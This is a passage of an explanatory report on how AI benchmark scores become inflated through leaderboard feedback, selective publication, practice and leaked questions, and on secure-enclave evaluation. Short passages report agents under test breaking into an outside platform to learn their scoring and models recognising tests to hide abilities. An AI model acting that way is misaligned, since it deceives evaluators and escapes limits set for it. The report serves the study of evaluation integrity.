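*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far an entrant can raise its score using only the scores reported for earlier entries. Suppose a competition asks for yes-or-no answers to n questions and reports the score of every entry. An entrant submits random answers k times, discards every entry that scored below half, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. The remaining entries agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The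 combined entry beats 50 per cent by an amount that grows with √(k/n). With 4,000 questions, 500 random entries give about 58 per cent, and with 100 questions, 100 entries give about 70 per cent. The entrant has learned nothing about the subject and would still score 50 per cent on new questions.

This attack requires choosing the answer to each question, which a developer can't do on a fully private test. The developer can only change the model and see its total score, and so learns about the test more slowly.

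ARC-AGI-1 leaked information in this way for years. In each of its puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024 and gave entrants about 10,000 scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) warned that each score could reveal a tiny amount about the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says teams could work out what the puzzles were like by noting which changes to their programs raised the score. Neither report estimates how many points this added.

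The organisers now score entries on one hidden set during the contest and use another for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2024* predicted that this would eliminate the risk of overfitting to the final set. That holds for one contest, but if the organisers reuse the final set every year, each year's results reveal a little more about it. The set used during the contest gets far more exposure. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025 alone.

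### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Computer scientists have designed ways to report scores that leak less information about the test. In *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper in *Science*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began by demonstrating the problem on random data. They gave each of 10,000 training examples 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could truly be more than 50 per cent accurate. A simulated analyst checked each attribute against a hidden set (the "holdout") of the same size, then selected the 500 that best matched the labels. A classifier built from those attributes appeared to be over 63 per cent accurate when tested on the same hidden set.

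Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the hidden set. For every statistic that the analyst wants to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program follows one rule:

- If the values on the training set and the hidden set differ by less than a threshold, plus a little random noise, report the training value.
- Otherwise, report the hidden value with random noise added.

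If a result holds up, the analyst learns only that the two values are close. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that the program's replies barely depend on any single hidden item. The analyst can therefore learn about the whole set but very little about individual items. If the hidden set is large enough, the reported values stay close to the truth with high probability, even when the analyst chooses each question in response to earlier replies. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number that fail grows no faster than the square of that size. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 per cent result.

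Using this method for an AI benchmark would require a public set that closely matches the private one. ARC-AGI-1 didn't meet this requirement because its public evaluation puzzles were generally easier than its private ones. The program would have detected a gap between public and private scores even for honest entrants, so it would have had to keep revealing private scores.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, needs no matching public set. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 point, and the leaderboard displays a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If an entrant's best is 60 and their new model scores 60.8, they still see 60. If it scores 61.4, they see that score rounded to 61. From most attempts, entrants therefore learn only that the new model was not a clear improvement, and they can climb a limited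 number of steps.

This rule limits the error in the best displayed score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the entrants choose their k submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). The Ladder achieves this limit by guaranteeing less than Thresholdout does, since only the best score has to be accurate. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can accurately answer more than about n² questions from a determined adversary.

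Blum and Hardt also devised a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, by requiring an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference between two entries. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the ranking barely changed. This suggests that organisers could adopt the Ladder with little effect on honest entrants' rankings, though that contest had little overfitting to correct.

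Neither guarantee is much use for a small test. For 100 items and 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's error bound, ignoring constants, is about 50 percentage points. The actual error could be far smaller, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that severely overfits the Ladder when the test set is small. The paper proposes displaying an estimate from random resamples of the items instead of the score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) also adds randomness, which lowers the error bound from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of items.

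### How much overfitting happened in practice

Researchers have reused some test sets for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for CIFAR-10, a popular set of small labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 4 to 10 per cent lower on the new images for a wide range of models. Newer models with higher original scores lost less, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made the newest models lose most, because their designers had the most past scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models were probably sensitive to slight differences between the old and new images.

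The same team found this pattern again with ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the models ranked in almost the same order on the new images, and that each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The old scores were therefore a good guide to which models were better and whether the field was improving, but they overstated how accurate the models would be on new images.

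Kaggle contests provide a broader check because their final rankings depend on a test set that entrants can use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than one hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves if they ignore small changes and look only at whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the name "leaderboard principle" for the assumption that researchers care only about such improvements.

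This history is only partly reassuring about private tests of language models. Kaggle entrants have a reason to avoid overfitting because they know a fresh test set will decide the prize, but a developer on a permanent leaderboard may never face a second test. The older test sets were also larger than many private benchmarks, which have a hundred items or fewer, compared with 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The error from the majority-vote attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, so the same number of submissions could produce ten times as much error on 100 items as on 10,000.

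### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also inflate a score without learning anything from feedback, by testing several versions and publishing the highest result. Luck affects every score, and the highest of several was probably helped by it. Suppose k versions are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the versions' true ability by c × σ, where c is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

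| Versions tested | c | Expected gain if σ is 2 points | Expected gain if σ is 7.6 points (43 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 19.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a developer can get it without enormous effort. The table overstates the gain when similar models answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions helps them all. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half what the table shows.

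The versions may also differ in ability, in which case part of the winner's lead reflects a real difference. When the spread in true ability equals the noise, half of the lead is luck on average. The bias largely cancels out of a trend if developers test the same number of versions every year. If they went from 10 versions to 27, with noise of 2 points, the highest score would rise by about 0.9 points without any progress.

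In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, allowed a few large companies to select versions in this way. The companies didn't have to publish every result. The researchers analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, they counted 43 private versions from Meta, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. They also counted 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and found none from academic laboratories. They couldn't see the private versions' final scores, so they couldn't establish how much Meta had gained.

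To estimate the gain, they submitted two identical copies of a model from the company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. If these were 95 per cent intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20 points on average. On the Elo scale, that gain corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of votes against an equally good rival. This is a small advantage in quality, but it is enough to pass several models in a crowded ranking. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference.

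The paper's simulations are less useful as a guide to the size of the gain. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions can't lower the expected top score. The gain from luck would disappear if the site discarded the votes from private testing and rated the released model from scratch, though the developer could still have chosen the version that the site's voters liked best.

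The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They had asked the organisers about unequal treatment in November 2024. The next month, the organisers published a policy promising to show models to visitors at a consistent rate. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues still found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

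### Practising on similar questions

A developer whose models appear often on Chatbot Arena also gets more of the visitors' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7 per cent. They then fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount the same. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

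Whether such a gain is inflation depends on what the test is supposed to measure. The fine-tuned model probably did get better at answering the kinds of questions that Arena visitors ask, which is useful to anyone who wants a model for those questions. But the higher win rate was misleading as evidence that the model had improved in general. Testers can check whether practice built an ability or only familiarity with the test's format by testing the same ability in an unfamiliar format. If the ability improved, scores should rise on both tests; otherwise, the gain should largely disappear on the second.

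Practice is a more serious problem for ARC-AGI, whose designers wanted to measure how well a system handles puzzles it could not have prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could prepare a model anyway, even if no hidden puzzle leaks. The model invents puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds the hidden set might contain. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models on its first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it.

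The foundation's published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and by convention each number stands for a colour. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", both correct matches. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC puzzles in training. But the practice puzzles have been public for years, so it could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages about them. The example doesn't show that Google trained on invented puzzles or how much the model's score benefited.

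Invented puzzles help on the hidden set. The team that won the 2025 contest used them heavily, and its small 4-billion-parameter model scored 24 per cent on the final private puzzles. The contest allowed this and the team published its method, but a commercial developer can do the same without disclosing it.

The foundation concludes that designers should make hidden tasks unlike the public examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. To check whether two games were too similar, its designers tried to write a single program that could solve both. They considered the games too similar if that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Making the hidden tasks different makes practice less useful, but it also rules out Thresholdout, which works only when the public and hidden items are alike. Testers therefore need separate protections against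 practice and repeated feedback.

### Hidden and random tests in game theory

Developers practise for a test because they can predict what will be on it, so a tester might do better by being unpredictable. Braverman and Garg, whose work Truong and colleagues review, studied people who work to change how they appear to a decision-maker. They showed that the most efficient decision rule must include some randomness, when efficiency counts both the accuracy of the decisions and the effort wasted on manipulation. They thought permanent secrecy was impractical because some information always leaks.

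Truong, Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation*. In their model, society cares about many tasks, the tester knows only some of them, and the developer may know others. If the tester scores the AI system on one task drawn at random from a hidden list, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be on it, which can include tasks the tester has never thought of. A poorly informed tester can therefore benefit from what the developer knows by revealing less.

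The benefit depends on what the developer believes about the test. A developer who correctly guesses that the tester cares mostly about mathematics will still train mostly for mathematics. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4 × B × D. B is the largest difference between any two models on a task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the real importance of the tasks, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The loss can never be larger than B, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.25.

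A score on one random task is also very noisy. Averaging over k tasks reduces the noise, but shows the developer more of what the tester tends to ask. In the model, the developer sees the tasks after each round, much as a company can record the questions sent to its API. After t rounds, with F possible tasks in all, the upper limit on the loss is

4B × kt / (kt + F)

With 400 possible tasks and 4 per round, the fraction kt / (kt + F) reaches 0.09 after ten rounds. With 32 per round it reaches 0.44, although each score has a standard error nearly three times smaller. A tester who wants precise scores, as a forecaster does, therefore reveals the test sooner. A fully private test would leak more slowly, because the developer learns only the scores.

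Drawing new questions from the same narrow list doesn't solve this, because the developer eventually learns what the list covers. Truong and colleagues recommend that the tester keep finding neglected tasks and adding them. They simulated this using 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The simulated tester began with tasks covering only four of eight skills. Without additions, the loss grew round after round, and it grew faster when the tester used more tasks per round. With regular additions, the loss rose at first and then fell.

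The simulated tester could add tasks much more easily than a real one can. Stanford's HELM adopted only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Adding tasks for neglected skills also changes what the test measures, so a higher score next year might reflect a better model or a different mix of tasks.

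## Keeping questions secret while a model answers them

The leading commercial models run on their owners' servers, so testing one normally sends the questions to the company that shouldn't have them. A private benchmark therefore stays out of training data only if the company discards the questions afterwards or the tester can run the model where the company can't see the questions.

Researchers have often unintentionally exposed benchmarks by sending questions to a model's provider. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey finding that 42 per cent of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used a service that didn't promise to exclude users' messages from training. They sent about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks, though OpenAI may have trained on few or none of them.

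### The mutual-privacy problem

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a tester can download them and run the test on its own computers. Owners of closed models won't hand over the weights, because they cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce and a thief could copy them or strip out their safeguards. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

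Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict with sets. Let P be what one side wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if either of these overlaps contains anything, and a mutual privacy problem exists if both do:

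P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> (what the owner hides and the evaluator requires)

P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> (what the evaluator hides and the owner requires)

The first overlap can include the model's weights, details of its training, and a version without safeguards. The second can include the questions. A company doesn't need to read them to have its model tested, but it may want to check that testers stay within agreed limits, for instance while they look for ways around its safeguards, and it can't monitor what they send without seeing the questions.

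Testers have little bargaining power because most outside testing is voluntary, and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse. Some companies also argue that they should see more of the test. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a company often knows best how to test its own model, but argue that testers would keep more of their independence if the company instead gave them better access and more information.

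### Promises not to keep the questions

The simplest arrangement is a contract for zero data retention, under which the company running the model processes each question, returns the answer and stores neither. ARC Prize requires such an agreement from every company whose models it tests. The tester has to trust the company to be honest and to avoid mistakes, such as an engineer leaving a log running.

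Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether anybody outside the company can verify that it keeps the promise. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that such contracts and a ban on logging have long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential. The technical report from the same project, however, says that these measures might not prevent accidental leaks. Neither document offers evidence of how often leaks happen. A tester would probably notice a leak only indirectly, if scores rose faster on old questions than on new ones.

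Companies can also withdraw the promise. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them, to support its safety work (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Anthropic said zero data retention would not be available for these models, and that it could keep data for longer during a safety investigation or if the law required it. It also said it would not train new Claude models on the data, in a statement that the user pseudosavant quoted in the technology forum discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

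*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under these terms. ARC Prize had no evidence that Anthropic would misuse the puzzles, but staff could read a stored copy and a thief could steal it. Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, following complaints from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had meanwhile announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts. By November, ARC Prize was listing scores for Claude Fable 5.2. While the dispute lasted, forecasters had no verified score for one of the summer's strongest models, for reasons unrelated to its ability.

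### Offline tests and ARC Prize's tiers

A developer can instead submit its whole program, which the tester runs on a computer with no internet connection. NIST's face recognition test and the ARC Prize contest on Kaggle both work this way. The tester still has to trust whoever operates the computer, but no longer has to trust the developer not to keep the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest having a neutral intermediary operate the computer, though companies would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

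Offline testing excludes any model whose owner won't provide a copy. The 2025 contest also limited each entry to about $50 of computing. Its most secure scores are therefore for small systems that anyone can download, and forecasters can learn little from them about the commercial models they mostly want to track.

ARC Prize deals with this by keeping two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for ARC-AGI-2. It sends the semi-private set to companies' APIs and reserves the private set for the final ranking of contest entries. Teams in the 2025 contest had to publish their code before they received official scores on the private set. Chollet and colleagues call the private set "theoretically free from leakage", although contest scores can still reveal a little about it. ARC Prize says the semi-private set may leak over time, and chose the name for that reason.

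To detect leaks, ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can most easily overfit to the public puzzles, which everybody has, so a gap that narrows over time may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked too. This works best for ARC-AGI-1, where the public set is easier and models normally score higher on it. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder, so models normally score higher on the semi-private games and a leak would widen the gap. The gap also shrinks without a leak as models approach 100 per cent on both sets. ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026 show models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, where a narrow gap would be almost no evidence of a leak.

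Independent developers can submit open-source programs for verification on the semi-private set. ARC Prize first reads the code to check that it doesn't log the puzzles or contact an unknown service. It then accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results agree to within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. With 120 puzzles, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 4.6 points, so an honest entry could easily miss the 3-point limit by chance.

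### Retiring questions

A tester who expects questions to leak can use each one for a limited time and then replace it. The tester still has to trust the company during that time, but a leak does less damage because the questions soon no longer count toward scores.

Using fewer questions per round makes a secret supply last longer but makes the scores less precise. A tester with 600 unused questions could run six rounds of 100, where a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points, or two rounds of 300, where the error falls to 2.9 points. Few groups can afford to write questions on the scale of MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium whose AILuminate test measures how models respond to dangerous or hateful requests. AILuminate began with 24,000 prompts written by people, and MLCommons keeps some in reserve so that it can rotate them. Even so, it expects the benchmark to degrade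 over time without continual maintenance.

ARC Prize instead retires whole benchmarks and aims to publish a new version roughly once a year, which leaves plenty of time for questions to be exposed. Between 7 October and 20 November 2026 alone, it listed results for 13 models from nine companies. Saturation can also end a benchmark's usefulness before leaks do. ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was scoring 100 per cent on it by that November. Each replacement interrupts the series of scores, so forecasters have to find a way to link the old test to the new one.

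### How secure hardware works

*TRUCE*, from Microsoft Research India, was an early proposal for testing a closed model while keeping both the model and the benchmark private. Its software supported five arrangements. Three required participants to trust the model's owner, the benchmark's owner or a third party, and the other two used secure hardware and cryptography.

Under the cryptographic option, the two sides compute the answers together without showing each other their data. In a simple version, a program splits each secret number into random-looking parts, such as 7 into 52 and −45, so that neither part alone reveals the number. Each side does arithmetic on its own parts, and they combine only the final results. Multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word. When Rajore and colleagues ran a test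 of 5,153 items on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, cryptography took 12.3 seconds per item, compared with 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine. At those speeds, the whole test takes about 17.5 hours instead of four and a half minutes. The two sides would also have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data.

Secure hardware added 1 per cent to the time per item. The model answers the questions inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that the computer's operator can't read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

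Before sending any questions, the tester needs to know that the enclave is genuine and what it will do with them. Remote attestation provides this check. Trask and colleagues describe the process, which in outline goes as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software that it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the software.
2. The chip signs a report of the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anybody check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
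3. The tester supplies a fresh random number that the report has to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The tester compares the hashes with those of the software that both sides agreed to run. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical program, the tester can work out the correct hashes independently.
5. If they match, the tester sends the questions through an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

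Attestation proves which software is running on a genuine chip, but not that the software is safe. A program that copied every question to the developer would still have a valid hash, so someone has to read the code first. This is a problem when the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions do calculations, such as adding two grids of numbers, and can't send anything out of the enclave.

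The tester still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret, and assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together to break the protection. The guarantee also fails if the secret numbers in the chip leak.

### The Google DeepMind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. A 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had used only public material, namely GPT-2 (a 2019 model) and five rows of a biology dataset. The new pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

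Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a cloud computer with a single NVIDIA H100 chip. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, supplied PySyft, the software through which each side submits its material and approves the other's code. MLCommons contributed reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted those prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

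The technical report describes three gaps in the protection, so it supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' unqualified statement that Google could not see the prompts. First, some proprietary code ran in the enclave without the inspection or the approved-list check that the method calls for, because Google's engineers found it too difficult to rewrite the model's software using only open-source parts. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and obtain the same hashes, because each build includes private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

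Google therefore owned the model, hosted the computer and was part of the system used to verify it. The cloud company hosting an enclave is usually assumed to have no particular reason to spy on its customers, but here it was the company that the testers wanted to keep from seeing the questions. There is no sign that Google tried to look, and doing so would have been much harder than reading an ordinary log. But AVERI still had to trust Google to a considerable extent, and a demonstration using another company's cloud and attestation service would be more convincing.

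Trask and colleagues published no scores. They also didn't compare results from the enclave with those from the ordinary API, which would have helped show whether the model behaves the same way in both. Attestation identifies the software, but testers also need to know whether the model in the enclave is the one that customers use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner could swap versions between a test and a release. They hope that cryptography will eventually rule this out.

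It is also uncertain how well the method will scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues plan to try that next. They say the method adds less than 5 per cent to the computing needed, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code reviews are now a bigger obstacle than computing. Governments may help to standardise these. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

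Enclaves keep test questions from leaking into training data while a model answers them. They don't protect questions that a developer obtained beforehand, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, or prevent developers from learning from repeated scores. The pilot tested safety behaviour, not ability, so forecasters don't yet have any capability results measured this way.

### Internet access and test recognition

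Many tests now involve agents, which can browse the web and run programs while they work on a task. An agent with a search engine may find the answer, or the material from which the tester wrote the question. An agent that pastes a private question into a search box also sends it to another company. ARC Prize keeps web search switched off for this reason. That protects the puzzles, but it would make little sense in a test of online research, because people use models with web access for that work. A tester can block particular websites instead, but has to think of every page that might help.

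Blocking works only if the agent stays within the limits of the test. According to METR, agents under test broke into an outside platform in July 2026, apparently to learn how they were being scored. Testers who rely on a secret answer key therefore have to protect it from the model as well as from the model's owner.

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen, as Gemini 3 Deep Think apparently did when it supplied the colours of ARC puzzles unprompted. Anthropic built Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests this may have let the company target the skills the benchmark tests, though it found no proof of training on the exact tasks.

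A model's recognition of a test matters most if the model then behaves differently. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars contained software that used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to infer whether an official test was under way, and the emission controls worked fully only during the test. Volkswagen probably needed detailed knowledge of the procedure to write such precise software, which is an argument for hiding a test's methods as well as its questions. Publishing a test's design, as Truong and colleagues recommend, gives developers and models more clues.

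An AI developer usually knows when outsiders are testing its model, so it may not need a detector to give them a different version. A model that recognises a test itself might answer more cautiously than usual or hide a dangerous ability, which would make its score too low. Varying the format and using tasks that resemble real work make tests harder to recognise. A secure enclave doesn't prevent recognition, because the model still has to read the question.

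## How results differ between public and private tests

If publishing a test inflates scores, models should do worse on equivalent unpublished questions. The cleanest comparison, from 2024, found that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the unpublished questions, while the strongest models scored almost the same on both. Later comparisons found larger gaps, but their public and private tests also differed in difficulty, subject or scoring, so publication may explain only part of those gaps.

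### What a fair comparison requires

Some testers publish part of a benchmark and withhold the rest, then check whether models do better on the published part, as *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes. Ideally, the tester would write one large pool of questions and split it randomly in half. The two halves would then be equally difficult on average, and any gap in a later model's scores beyond sampling error would come from publication. But with 500 questions in each half and scores near 50 per cent, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 percentage points, so the comparison would miss a small inflation of scores on the published half.

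Testers write most private sets later than the public ones or take them from a different source, instead of splitting one set at random. The private set may simply be harder, as the new images that Recht and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 probably were.

A model trained before the public questions appeared can help separate difficulty from inflation. Suppose such a model scores 62 per cent on the public set and 56 per cent on the private one. It can't have seen either, so the 6-point gap reflects difficulty. If a newer model scores 80 and 66 per cent, difficulty explains 6 points of its 14-point gap, and publication is the likely cause of the other 8. This subtraction assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for weak and strong models, which often isn't true. If a few private questions were made much harder, a weak model's score might barely change, because it would have missed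 them anyway, while a strong model's might fall by several points.

Even with a perfect split, comparing scores on the public and private halves of a test doesn't reveal inflation that affects both equally. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on a test's questions from training on its task, for example by practising thousands of similar multiple-choice questions. They don't regard training on the task as malpractice, but show that it distorts comparisons between models because some developers do much more of it than others. Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. Practising the task can help equally on public and private questions, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR.

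### GSM1k

Scale AI came close to the ideal comparison in 2024 with GSM1k, a private test modelled on GSM8K, the public set of school arithmetic problems that most developers were then using to demonstrate reasoning. Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the originals on the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answers. To check the match, it tested people who hadn't written any of the problems. They tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded about 22 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. They also solved about as many new problems as original ones in 15 minutes.

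Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 13 points in the first version of the paper and up to 8 in the final one. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, so the cause was probably something in how their developers trained them rather than chance. For a model scoring around 70 per cent, the standard error of the gap between the two tests is about 1.8 points, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points could be.

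The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time scored little or no lower on the private GSM1k than on the public GSM8K. Their training data may have been cleaner, but strong models also gain less from having seen the test problems. A model that can already solve 95 per cent of the problems gains only 1.5 points from memorising 30 per cent of the test, which is too little for GSM1k to detect reliably. The result shows that GSM8K didn't badly overstate how well these models did arithmetic, but they may still have seen the test.

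Scale AI also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K problems word for word, a sign of memorisation. Models more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship explained only about a third of the variation in rank. Some of the rest may come from developers using GSM8K scores to choose training data or decide which version of a model to release. Even the models with the largest drops could still solve many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorising some answers.

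GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest because its problems are far too easy to separate current models. Nobody has matched a private copy to a hard, long agent task with the same care. A writer can count the steps in an arithmetic problem, but it is much less obvious what would make two month-long software projects equally difficult.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has a public and a private set of programming tasks from real software projects. The two sets are harder to compare than they look. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, whose licences Scale AI hoped would deter companies from training on the code. The private set, called the commercial set, has 276 tasks from 18 private code bases that belong to start-ups. Scale AI publishes scores on these tasks but not the tasks themselves.

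| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |

GPT-5's drop is about three standard errors, so the commercial tasks were harder for it. Claude Opus 4.1's drop is less than two and could be chance. The two models also swapped ranks, but Claude's 2.9-point lead on the commercial set is too small to show that it was better there.

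The public and private sets aren't matched, so the drops in score don't measure contamination. A start-up's code may have thinner documentation, unusual conventions or fewer tests than an established open-source project, any of which could make its tasks harder for a model that had seen neither codebase. An experienced programmer might well do worse on it too. Faulty tasks, which OpenAI also suspected in this benchmark, may be more common in one set than the other.

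The models were probably trained on much of the open-source code, but they can't have been trained on the start-ups' private code unless it leaked. Whether this advantage inflates the public score depends on what the score is used for. The score is too high for a company with private software, because the model won't have been trained on that company's code either. It may be about right for someone who maintains a popular open-source project, because the model will have been trained on that project's code.

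Scale AI also withheld 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which would make a better comparison with the public set because the projects are similar. Higher scores on the public set would suggest that models had learned from the published benchmark. The comparison wouldn't show how much they had gained from training on the projects' code, since that is online for both sets.

### The Artificial Analysis index

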